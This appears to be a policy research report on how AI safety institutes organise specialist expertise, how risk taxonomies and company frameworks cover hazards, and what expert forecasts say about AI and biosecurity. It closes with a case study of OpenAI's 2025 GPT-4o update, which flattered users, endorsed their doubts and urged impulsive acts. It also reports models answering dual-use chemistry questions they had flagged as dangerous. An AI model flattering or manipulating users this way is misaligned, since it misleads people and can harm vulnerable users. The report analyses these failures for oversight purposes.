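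AISI has also had to speed up recruitment. Civil service law normally requires fair and open competition, but the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, which describes the case in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission began a trial of "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the selection process fit agreed limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported on how it used the approvals, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts.

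Such appointments are often temporary. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as approved for 24 months. In its *Response* to a question about appointments by exception, DSIT said that AISI had made some short-term appointments of people with skills the civil service lacked. Temporary appointments work reasonably well for a programmer who can start at once and leave behind working code, but less well for someone whose main value is knowing which biologist to ask about which model. The quick route also can't speed up hiring much for Chem Bio, where candidates must pass an in-depth background check that is unlikely to finish within a week.

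### What the 2025 change of remit left out

In 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias, copyright or freedom of speech. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reports that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected to this change.

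The narrower remit is defensible because an institute with about 100 technical staff cannot study everything. People outside government can investigate bias in a released model without security clearance or early access, but they would find it much harder to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make nerve agents.

Bias and security problems sometimes overlap. Suppose a company protects its model with a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and the filter blocks legitimate scientists more often if they write in imperfect English. Some of them may switch to a model without safeguards. A safeguards tester might record that the filter stops attackers, and a discrimination researcher might never see the filter because it is part of a security programme. Recognising the hazard takes knowledge of both security and bias, and AISI no longer focuses on bias.

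AISI still does a good deal of social science. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, following an earlier study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In April 2026 it reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. In June it released a test of whether models disclose that they are AI systems, covering speech and text in five languages. These topics fit a security remit because a hostile state or a fraudster could exploit all of these behaviours.

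Everyday office use of models fits it less well. AISI ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much models raise productivity in common tasks, but that is a different question from whether staff have stopped checking a model's work. The over-trusting office described earlier seems most likely to belong to Societal Resilience, whose subject is so broad that the problem could easily be overlooked there.

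Six of AISI's blog posts from the first ten months of 2026 carry the Red Team's label, and two carry the Human Influence team's. This is a crude measure, since some posts have no team label and some research takes years, but it suggests that social science is now a small part of an institute concerned mostly with technical attacks and failures.

### Close to ministers, dependent on companies

AISI is unusually well connected for a research organisation. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyber risks and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on frontier AI. In 2026 the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Computer Weekly reported that the government's reason was that advances in AI require "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from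 the centre".

AISI's Directors wrote directly to the prime minister at the end of November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The day after he received the letter, he read parts of it to a committee of MPs, including a warning that companies are using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If AISI's specialists identify a boundary hazard, they therefore have a quick way to tell someone who can give orders to several departments at once.

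They have no such power over AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A team that tests models shortly before release could lose most of its testing time to such a delay, and this would probably first affect the assessment of hazards that require several specialists to compare notes.

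Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute's record, want it to rely less on pre-release testing. They suggest that it support private testing firms and research on verifying AI systems, while avoiding tasks that would overstretch its technical staff. AISI would provide testing software and help set the requirements for the firms, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them.

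### A small American centre and its partners

The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If it also had an eighth of AISI's staff, that would be about 25 people. Excluding managers and administrators, that would leave perhaps three specialists for each of the six fields a company might need to cover.

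CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still open in November.

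Meanwhile the White House was taking a larger role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to that report, the commerce secretary had six months earlier invited the two men to help manage the centre, and a White House official mentioned coordination problems. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, so the details of the arrangement are less certain than the budget or the resignations.

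CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the government to rebuild its expertise. Other observers think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase its funding.

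The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and its reply did not address the halt to publication. It said that the president had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

The change in reporting lines could help or hurt work on hazards that span several fields. A White House office can bring together biodefence, cybersecurity and commerce officials more easily than a small unit within NIST can. But specialists who expect a finding to cause political trouble have a reason to keep uncertain concerns to themselves, and hazards that span fields begin as uncertain concerns. Ending publication does clearer harm, because a biosecurity specialist at a university can no longer read what CAISSI's security testers found.

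With so few people, CAISSI needs partners. One is the company Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems and signed a joint research agreement with the centre in February 2025. Their first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring people together, while Scale contributed its experience of building tests. Experts compiled 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

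DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, because earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model flagged that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

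The last result illustrates what a mixed team can add. A chemist can judge how dangerous an answer is, but someone who studies models is needed to check whether the refusals match the danger. The project covers only one field, though Scale's head of policy said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for any field the government cares about. A series of such tests could cover chemistry, biology and cybersecurity thoroughly and still contain no question that requires knowledge of two of them. Testing is also part of Scale's business, so the company has a commercial reason to favour problems that another test can solve.

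An unexpected advantage of the partnership is that Scale could describe its findings publicly when CAISSI was not releasing its own reports. Similarly, in July AISI published an assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out with the American centre. Partners give a small agency another way to make its work public, although the partners decide what to publish. CAISSI's own staff can also work across fields, as they did when testing an OpenAI agent.

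### Advisers and contractors in the EU

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model when the company's information is insufficient or when the office is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Some of those experts can come from the Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 specialists who must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

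Sixty people could cover every field in the EU Code several times over, at a much lower cost than a permanent institute. However, they are advisers with other jobs, and the wording of the alert suits hazards that one specialist can recognise alone, such as a virologist seeing a model give dangerous advice. A security specialist who knows only that an agent is easy to hijack, and vaguely suspects that its equipment might matter, has nothing concrete to report. The panel could let members circulate such half-formed concerns privately before anyone has to justify an alert.

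The AI Office uses contractors for regular technical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for help with AI safety, in separate lots that included CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Separate lots let specialist organisations bid for the work they do best. They also leave hazards that combine the Code's four risks uncovered, unless the AI Office pays someone to examine the combinations or makes the contractors meet. Otherwise only the office's own staff would see all the results, much as only OpenAI's employees do when outside testers work under non-disclosure agreements.

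Countries with smaller institutes can get some expertise from partners abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings and work together on how to evaluate models. A joint international exercise in 2025 had already tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. With such arrangements, a small country doesn't have to hire a specialist in every field, but a shared finding helps only if someone in the country can see how it applies to a local hospital or power station.

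### A separate lab for biosecurity

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced another specialist body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing and free use of their models. It will bring together AI researchers and biologists, advised by a scientific committee from universities, industry and charities. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

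The new lab will use AI to defend against disease, which is largely different from Chem Bio's work of testing whether AI models could help cause it, but the two could strengthen each other. People who build systems to detect outbreaks learn which threats would escape notice, and Chem Bio's testers could use that knowledge to decide which of a model's abilities matter most. The lab will also employ people who work on AI and biology every day, and over time it could train specialists in both fields, who are in demand.

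The lab also poses risks. The lab and AISI will recruit from the same few people, and the lab, as an independent body, may be able to pay more. It would also separate some of the country's best AI biologists from AISI's cyber and human-influence teams. The announcement mentions AISI as a model for attracting talent but does not name it among the lab's partners, which include public health, animal health and defence agencies. Most of the lab's initial backing comes from two companies whose models AISI tests, which could make the lab's staff slower to criticise those models.

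The earlier model of a two-part hazard gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the new lab raised the chance that someone recognises the biological half from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of finding the whole hazard would rise by half. A fall of more than a third in c would cancel the gain, and moving biologists out of the organisation where the security specialists work could cause a fall that large.

The lab should improve Britain's biological defences, but it will probably weaken the joint view of AI hazards unless the government connects it to AISI. Seconding a few staff in each direction would cost little, as would keeping a shared list of hazards with a named owner for each one that concerns both bodies. The same applies to cybersecurity, because the October package also included £70 million for a new centre to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and £60 million for AI-based cyber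 defence.

### Three ways to assemble the fields

| | Many fields in one institute (AISI) | Small core with partners (CAISSI) | Regulator with panel and contractors (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of expertise | Broad, but one remit limits it | Depends on the partners | Broad, but mostly part-time |
| Who can connect findings | Colleagues and a shared research head | A few staff, who may be overloaded | AI Office staff, or panel members if they meet |
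| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to demand access |
| Main weakness | One political decision can remove a field | Loss of a few people or of publication | Gaps between contracts and between advisers |

AISI's arrangement is the best suited to boundary hazards, because its specialists can talk to one another every day and report to the same research head. This judgment rests on AISI's structure and a few examples of its work, since nobody has given the three bodies the same model and compared their findings. Having the specialists in one organization is also a weakness, because when the government dropped bias from AISI's remit, the change applied to every team at once. In a more dispersed system, some partner or panel member would probably have continued that work.

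A small country, or a government with $10 million to spend, cannot copy AISI. It would do better to use its few permanent jobs for people who can work across fields, and to contract out most single-field testing. CAISSI already contracts out such testing through its partnership with Scale. Building the permanent team requires stable jobs and a director who stays long enough to learn what each person knows.

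## Reviews and surveys: which hazards get covered and where experts disagree

A company or government that can hire only a few specialists has to decide which fields matter most, and it can start with lists of known AI risks. Researchers have compared dozens of these lists to see what they leave out, and have asked panels of experts how likely particular disasters are. These studies draw on far more documents and people than any one institute's experience does, but they are further from the actual work, because a company can name a hazard in a document without employing anyone who understands it.

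### What 74 lists of AI risks contain

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a public database of AI risks that others had listed. Their searches found 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked the most promising first, so the researchers could stop after screening 7,945, and 43 documents met their criteria. They later added 31 more recommended by experts and the public. The March 2026 version covers 1,725 entries from these 74 documents, which are mostly academic papers and preprints.

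The researchers recorded each risk as its authors had presented it, and one researcher then categorized it. One set of categories describes causes: whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. The other describes hazards and harms in seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Individual documents cover between one and 20 subdomains, with a median of eight.

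| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 34% | 7% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
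| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

AI welfare, the possibility that people could mistreat AI systems that have feelings, appears in only two documents. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, are also among the least covered. For example, pricing programs may learn to keep prices high together, a boundary hazard because recognising it takes knowledge of both machine learning and markets. Some of the documents predate the widespread use of AI agents, which may partly explain the gap. Two-thirds of the documents leave out over-reliance, such as when an office stops checking its model's work.

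The share of entries in the last column is a poor measure of how much attention a subject gets, because one specialised report that divides its subject finely can add many entries. Multi-agent risks and false information each account for 3% of entries, yet about five times as many documents mention false information as mention multi-agent risks.

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository had about 770 entries from 43 documents, or 18 per document, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The nine documents added in December 2025 contributed about 200 more, or 22 per document. But different authors often describe the same risk in different words, so we can't tell from these counts whether new hazards are still turning up at the same rate.

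### What the counts hide

How complete a document looks depends on how finely one divides the subject. The average document touches on 67% of the seven domains but only a third of the 24 subdomains, and the share would probably be lower still with 100 subdomains. One of the 24 combines cyberattacks with weapons, so a document that mentions only malware gets the same credit as one that discusses engineered viruses. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 60% in the table how many lists include biosecurity.

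The data capture boundary hazards less well, because a coder files an entry that fits several subdomains under the single most relevant one. Someone coding the hijackable laboratory agent would have to choose between security flaws and weapons, and either choice would remove the combination from the data. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture interactions between risks, and they expect new risks to emerge where their domains meet, for instance when language models control robots. The 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, and the data do not show which of these any document discusses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which sorts risks into five areas by their main impact, likewise notes that a single incident often involves several areas.

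The researchers also measured coverage only against hazards that someone had already written down. They started with a classification by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and revised it until it fit the relevant entries in their collection. A hazard that appears in none of the documents therefore has no subdomain of its own, and omitting it doesn't lower any document's measured coverage. Weidinger is also the lead author of three of the 74 documents, which cover 13, 13 and 15 subdomains, so the percentages partly reflect one group's view counted three times. The researchers excluded documents about a single type of risk because they wanted broad classifications, but a biosecurity specialist might publish a more detailed list in such a document.

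The tables are still useful for deciding what to read. The broadest document, led by Gipiškis, misses four subdomains, but one led by Uuk and one of Weidinger's together cover all four. A reader would need to know what each document contains to choose those three. Someone who picked ten of the 74 at random would have about a one-in-four chance of finding any mention of AI welfare, and roughly an even chance of finding multi-agent risks. As with analysts, choosing lists that differ is better than just collecting more of them.

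Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist. A checklist can prompt a team to ask about over-reliance, but the team still needs someone who knows how to look for it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the repository a map of the territory that does not show how to measure any single risk, and treats this as a trade-off for being comprehensive.

### Companies rarely promise to look for new kinds of risk

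*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what AI companies commit to in their safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one following a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

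A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first scored risk identification, and two others checked the results for consistency. Overall scores are averages weighted by how important the researchers judged each criterion to be.

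The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest at 32%, followed by Anthropic at 26%, while Cohere, Microsoft and Naver each scored 7%.

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage of known areas of risk | Best scores: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Reasons for leaving areas out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| A process for finding new areas of risk | All between 0% and 10% |
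| Models of how risks lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, others 4–29% |
| Use of red-team findings in those models | All 10% or below |

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas. Only Google DeepMind covers all four areas the researchers suggested: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and AI systems that do machine-learning research.

A company that adopted the best existing policy on every criterion would score 47% for risk identification, well above the highest-scoring company. This resembles the gain from pooling several inspectors' lists, and it would take little effort because competitors have already published their policies. But copying them would hardly help with finding new areas of risk, where no company scores above 10%.

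These low scores are good evidence that companies have not publicly committed to looking for new risks, but weak evidence that they don't look for them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks, reasoning that a research paper may describe an experiment that has since ended, whereas a framework commits the company to continue. The scores therefore leave out work such as OpenAI's open-ended testing, which found that a speech model unintentionally imitated its users.

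The criteria for including a risk may favour some fields over others. OpenAI and Meta publish theirs, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other things. A pandemic fits these criteria much better than an office that gradually stops checking its model's work, because the change in the office is slow, hard to measure in advance and possibly reversible. Criteria like these can exclude much of what a social scientist would notice, and can do so before anyone considers hiring one.

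Stelling and colleagues assessed only whether commitments exist, not their quality. They point out that a company could earn credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise. Similarly, a framework may list both biological weapons and manipulation even if an experienced virologist worked on the first and nobody competent worked on the second. Companies can also fail to keep their commitments. xAI scored 22% for risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind, but released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results.

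The scores also depend heavily on what the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave it 5%. The scores for G42 and Anthropic call for further caution, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had assessed.

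### Capabilities get more attention than conditions of use

Ziosi and colleagues' review of AI risk management found that many company frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as helping to make CBRN weapons, and on how it tends to behave, such as undermining safeguards. The frameworks deal less systematically with the actions that a model's tools and permissions make possible (its affordances) and with the setting in which people use it.

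This can miss hazards like the laboratory agent. The same model might be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous when insecure software connects it to laboratory equipment. A test of its biology knowledge would give the same result in both cases.

Ziosi and colleagues use "risk source", a term from international standards that is broader than "hazard". It includes features of an organisation that are not harmful in themselves, such as ambiguity about who has the authority to decide. By this definition, if nobody is responsible for a hazard, that lack of responsibility is also a risk source. A framework built around model capabilities has no obvious place to record it.

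The review treats the neglect of affordances and settings as a shortcoming in how known methods are applied, not a scientific dispute. One plausible reason for the neglect is that machine-learning staff can test a model's abilities on their own computers before release, while finding out how a hospital or bank will connect the model to its systems requires security staff, social scientists and the customers themselves. Many harms also emerge only after other companies have built the model into their products.

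Adding "conditions of use" to every framework would help, but Koessler and Schuett's warning about a misleading sense of completeness would still apply. A company could tick off all 24 of the repository's subdomains without examining any of the 276 pairs they form. Records of past incidents provide a partial check on such lists, but many incident databases rely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues note that these reports may favour the most publicised events over the most likely or most severe ones.

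### When biologists forecast machine learning

Surveys can show whether experts agree on the size of the risks that documents identify. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models met certain benchmarks, such as matching a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems.

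According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, neither the experts nor the superforecasters expected models to reach such benchmarks before 2030. Work by SecureBio indicated that models had already met some of them, which made those forecasts about five years or more too late. OpenAI's o3, for example, had scored about twice as high as the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test.

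The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, a combination that does not include machine learning.

This is a good reason not to rely on biologists to predict when a model will acquire a skill, but it does not show that they predict this worse than other people. The superforecasters made the same mistake, and the study had no comparison group of machine-learning researchers.

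The error matters because an overall estimate of the risk depends on both fields. Suppose the risk is 0.3% if models lack the relevant abilities and 1.5% if they have them, and let q be the probability that they have them. The overall risk, in percent, is then

0.3(1 − q) + 1.5q.

A biologist who gives the abilities a 10% chance of arriving in time would estimate 0.42%. If the abilities are already here, the same biological judgement leads to an estimate of 1.5%, more than three times as high. A company could therefore ask biologists for the two conditional figures and machine-learning specialists for q, so that each group answers the part it understands. Both groups would need to mean the same thing by "the relevant abilities".

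### Beginners at the laboratory bench

Specialists can also make the opposite error. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a human uplift study. The non-profit organisation Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned some participants to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well. The models were from the summer of 2025, and some had their biological safeguards removed.

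| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, but the table suggests that their main error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, which has nothing to do with AI. Their median forecast for novices without AI was more than four times too high. Their median for novices with AI was 10 percentage points higher still, close to the superforecasters' gap of 8, so the two groups seem to have overestimated AI's help by a similar amount. OpenAI's expert probing, in which specialists judge a model's value to a novice, is open to the same error about beginners.

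The comparison is only suggestive. With 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the researchers' resampling checks. The trial was also small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

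The two surveys suggest that biologists' forecasts can't be corrected by making them all more alarming or all less alarming. Experts were too slow to expect high scores on laboratory problems and too quick to expect practical help for beginners, so either change would fix one error and worsen the other. Machine-learning specialists might not have done better on the second question, since they may know even less about why cells die when a beginner handles them.

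### How much agreement is worth

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, defined this time as one that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A company would do very different work if it planned for the lower figure rather than the higher.

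Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The range of estimates narrowed considerably, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much they were responding to the evidence and how much to each other.

People with similar training may agree even without seeing one another's answers, because they have read the same papers and learned the same assumptions. Suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, and that all the experts are equally accurate. The average of n experts is then only as reliable as the average of

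n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

experts whose errors are independent. If ρ is 0.5, a panel of 46 is worth about two independent experts, and no number of additional colleagues with the same background can raise it above two. If ρ is 0.1, the panel is worth about eight. These correlations are only illustrations, as the surveys do not measure them. But they show why a large panel from one field can be less informative than it looks.

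### Similar findings, different urgency

Disagreement can also be misleading, because experts may be studying different things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies of Sciences and one from the research organisation RAND. According to the paper, the reports agree that today's AI cannot create a biological threat fully automatically and that an attacker would still need substantial expertise in bioscience.

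The National Academies' report is much less urgent in tone than RAND's, partly because the two reports examine different kinds of AI. The National Academies' report mainly covers biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for tasks such as engineering proteins, and only briefly mentions general-purpose models as a possible future concern. RAND mainly assessed large language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology.

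This could easily mislead a government. Özcan and colleagues point out that one framing supports continued monitoring and the other supports earlier prevention. An official who reads only the first report might delay hiring, while one who reads both might conclude that biologists are divided, even though the reports' main findings are compatible. Özcan and colleagues want specialists to work alongside government AI institutes over time instead of giving one-off advice, and to map the separate areas of risk in more detail.

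More detailed maps would help officials see which report applies to which system, but they could also reinforce the division between general-purpose models and biological design tools. A general-purpose model belongs to both areas when it operates a biological design tool for a user who could not operate it alone. Assessing it requires someone who knows what the tool can make and someone who knows what the model can do unaided, and the two need a reason to share what they know.

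## Case reports: hazards that fell between fields

Lists and surveys record what experts think about hazards. A case report can add who knew about a particular hazard at the time and whether anyone was responsible for acting on it. Few organisations publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct such a case, but OpenAI has done so twice, once after a failure and once after a success.

### The update that flattered its users

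On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence to withdraw it. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

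OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

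Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account and OpenAI's own show roughly who knew what.

| People at OpenAI | What they knew or measured | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Policy researchers | From 2020, that vulnerable people were relying on chatbots emotionally | The argument then was about another company's app, Replika |
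| Researchers on emotional reliance | That the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes | Their work had not yet become a release test |
| Safety testers | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm, plus answers about suicide and health | They had no test for sycophancy |
| Product staff | That trial users liked the update and were more likely to come back daily | These results favoured release |
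| Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone | That the update felt wrong | They had a judgement but no measurement |
| Investigators of misuse | Fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation | They were not yet looking for users in distress |

Some of this knowledge predated the update. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before the update, Sam Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it.

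The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had named the problem. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though some said the model felt "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test report. In OpenAI's version, nobody had quite recognised the hazard, whereas in the employees' version a team had recognised it but lacked the authority to act.

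OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the unease of a few experienced people, and it chose the numbers, which it has since called "the wrong call". A test for sycophancy was certainly feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

### Training, product or mental health?

The hazard spanned all three fields. The reward signals used in training caused it. OpenAI based the decision to release on product measures, namely how much trial users liked the model and how often they returned. The most serious harm was to mental health, the field in which OpenAI had the least expertise close to the decision. Its expert testers were experienced model designers, and its account of the review mentions no clinicians.

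In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, and together contribute to delusional ideas. This mechanism would make AI psychosis a boundary hazard. A model designer might see flattery as merely irritating, while a psychiatrist unfamiliar with reward signals would have no reason to expect a model update to make the chatbot agree with patients more. The mechanism is provisional, but a release team didn't need to prove it before asking a psychiatrist for an opinion.

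The best hazard owner was probably whoever could refuse the release. Training staff could repair the model and clinicians could describe the harm, but neither could do much once the product side had decided to release it.

Withdrawing the update did not remove the hazard. OpenAI restored a version from March, and Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic also applied to it. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The update lasted only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Without a comparison group, the search cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but the cases suggest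 that OpenAI's published review dealt with only a small part of the problem.

### The clinicians who came afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It then brought in the clinical expertise that had been missing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's actual ones and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for later models.

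The clinicians gave the same verdict on a response only 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement would be expected by chance. How much depends on how often they approved responses. If they approved half, two people guessing at that rate would agree 50% of the time, so 74% agreement, the midpoint, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they approved 80%, guessing would produce 68% agreement, and 74% is less than a fifth of the way. As with the virologists and their laboratory questions, one clinician's opinion is weak grounds for approving a model.

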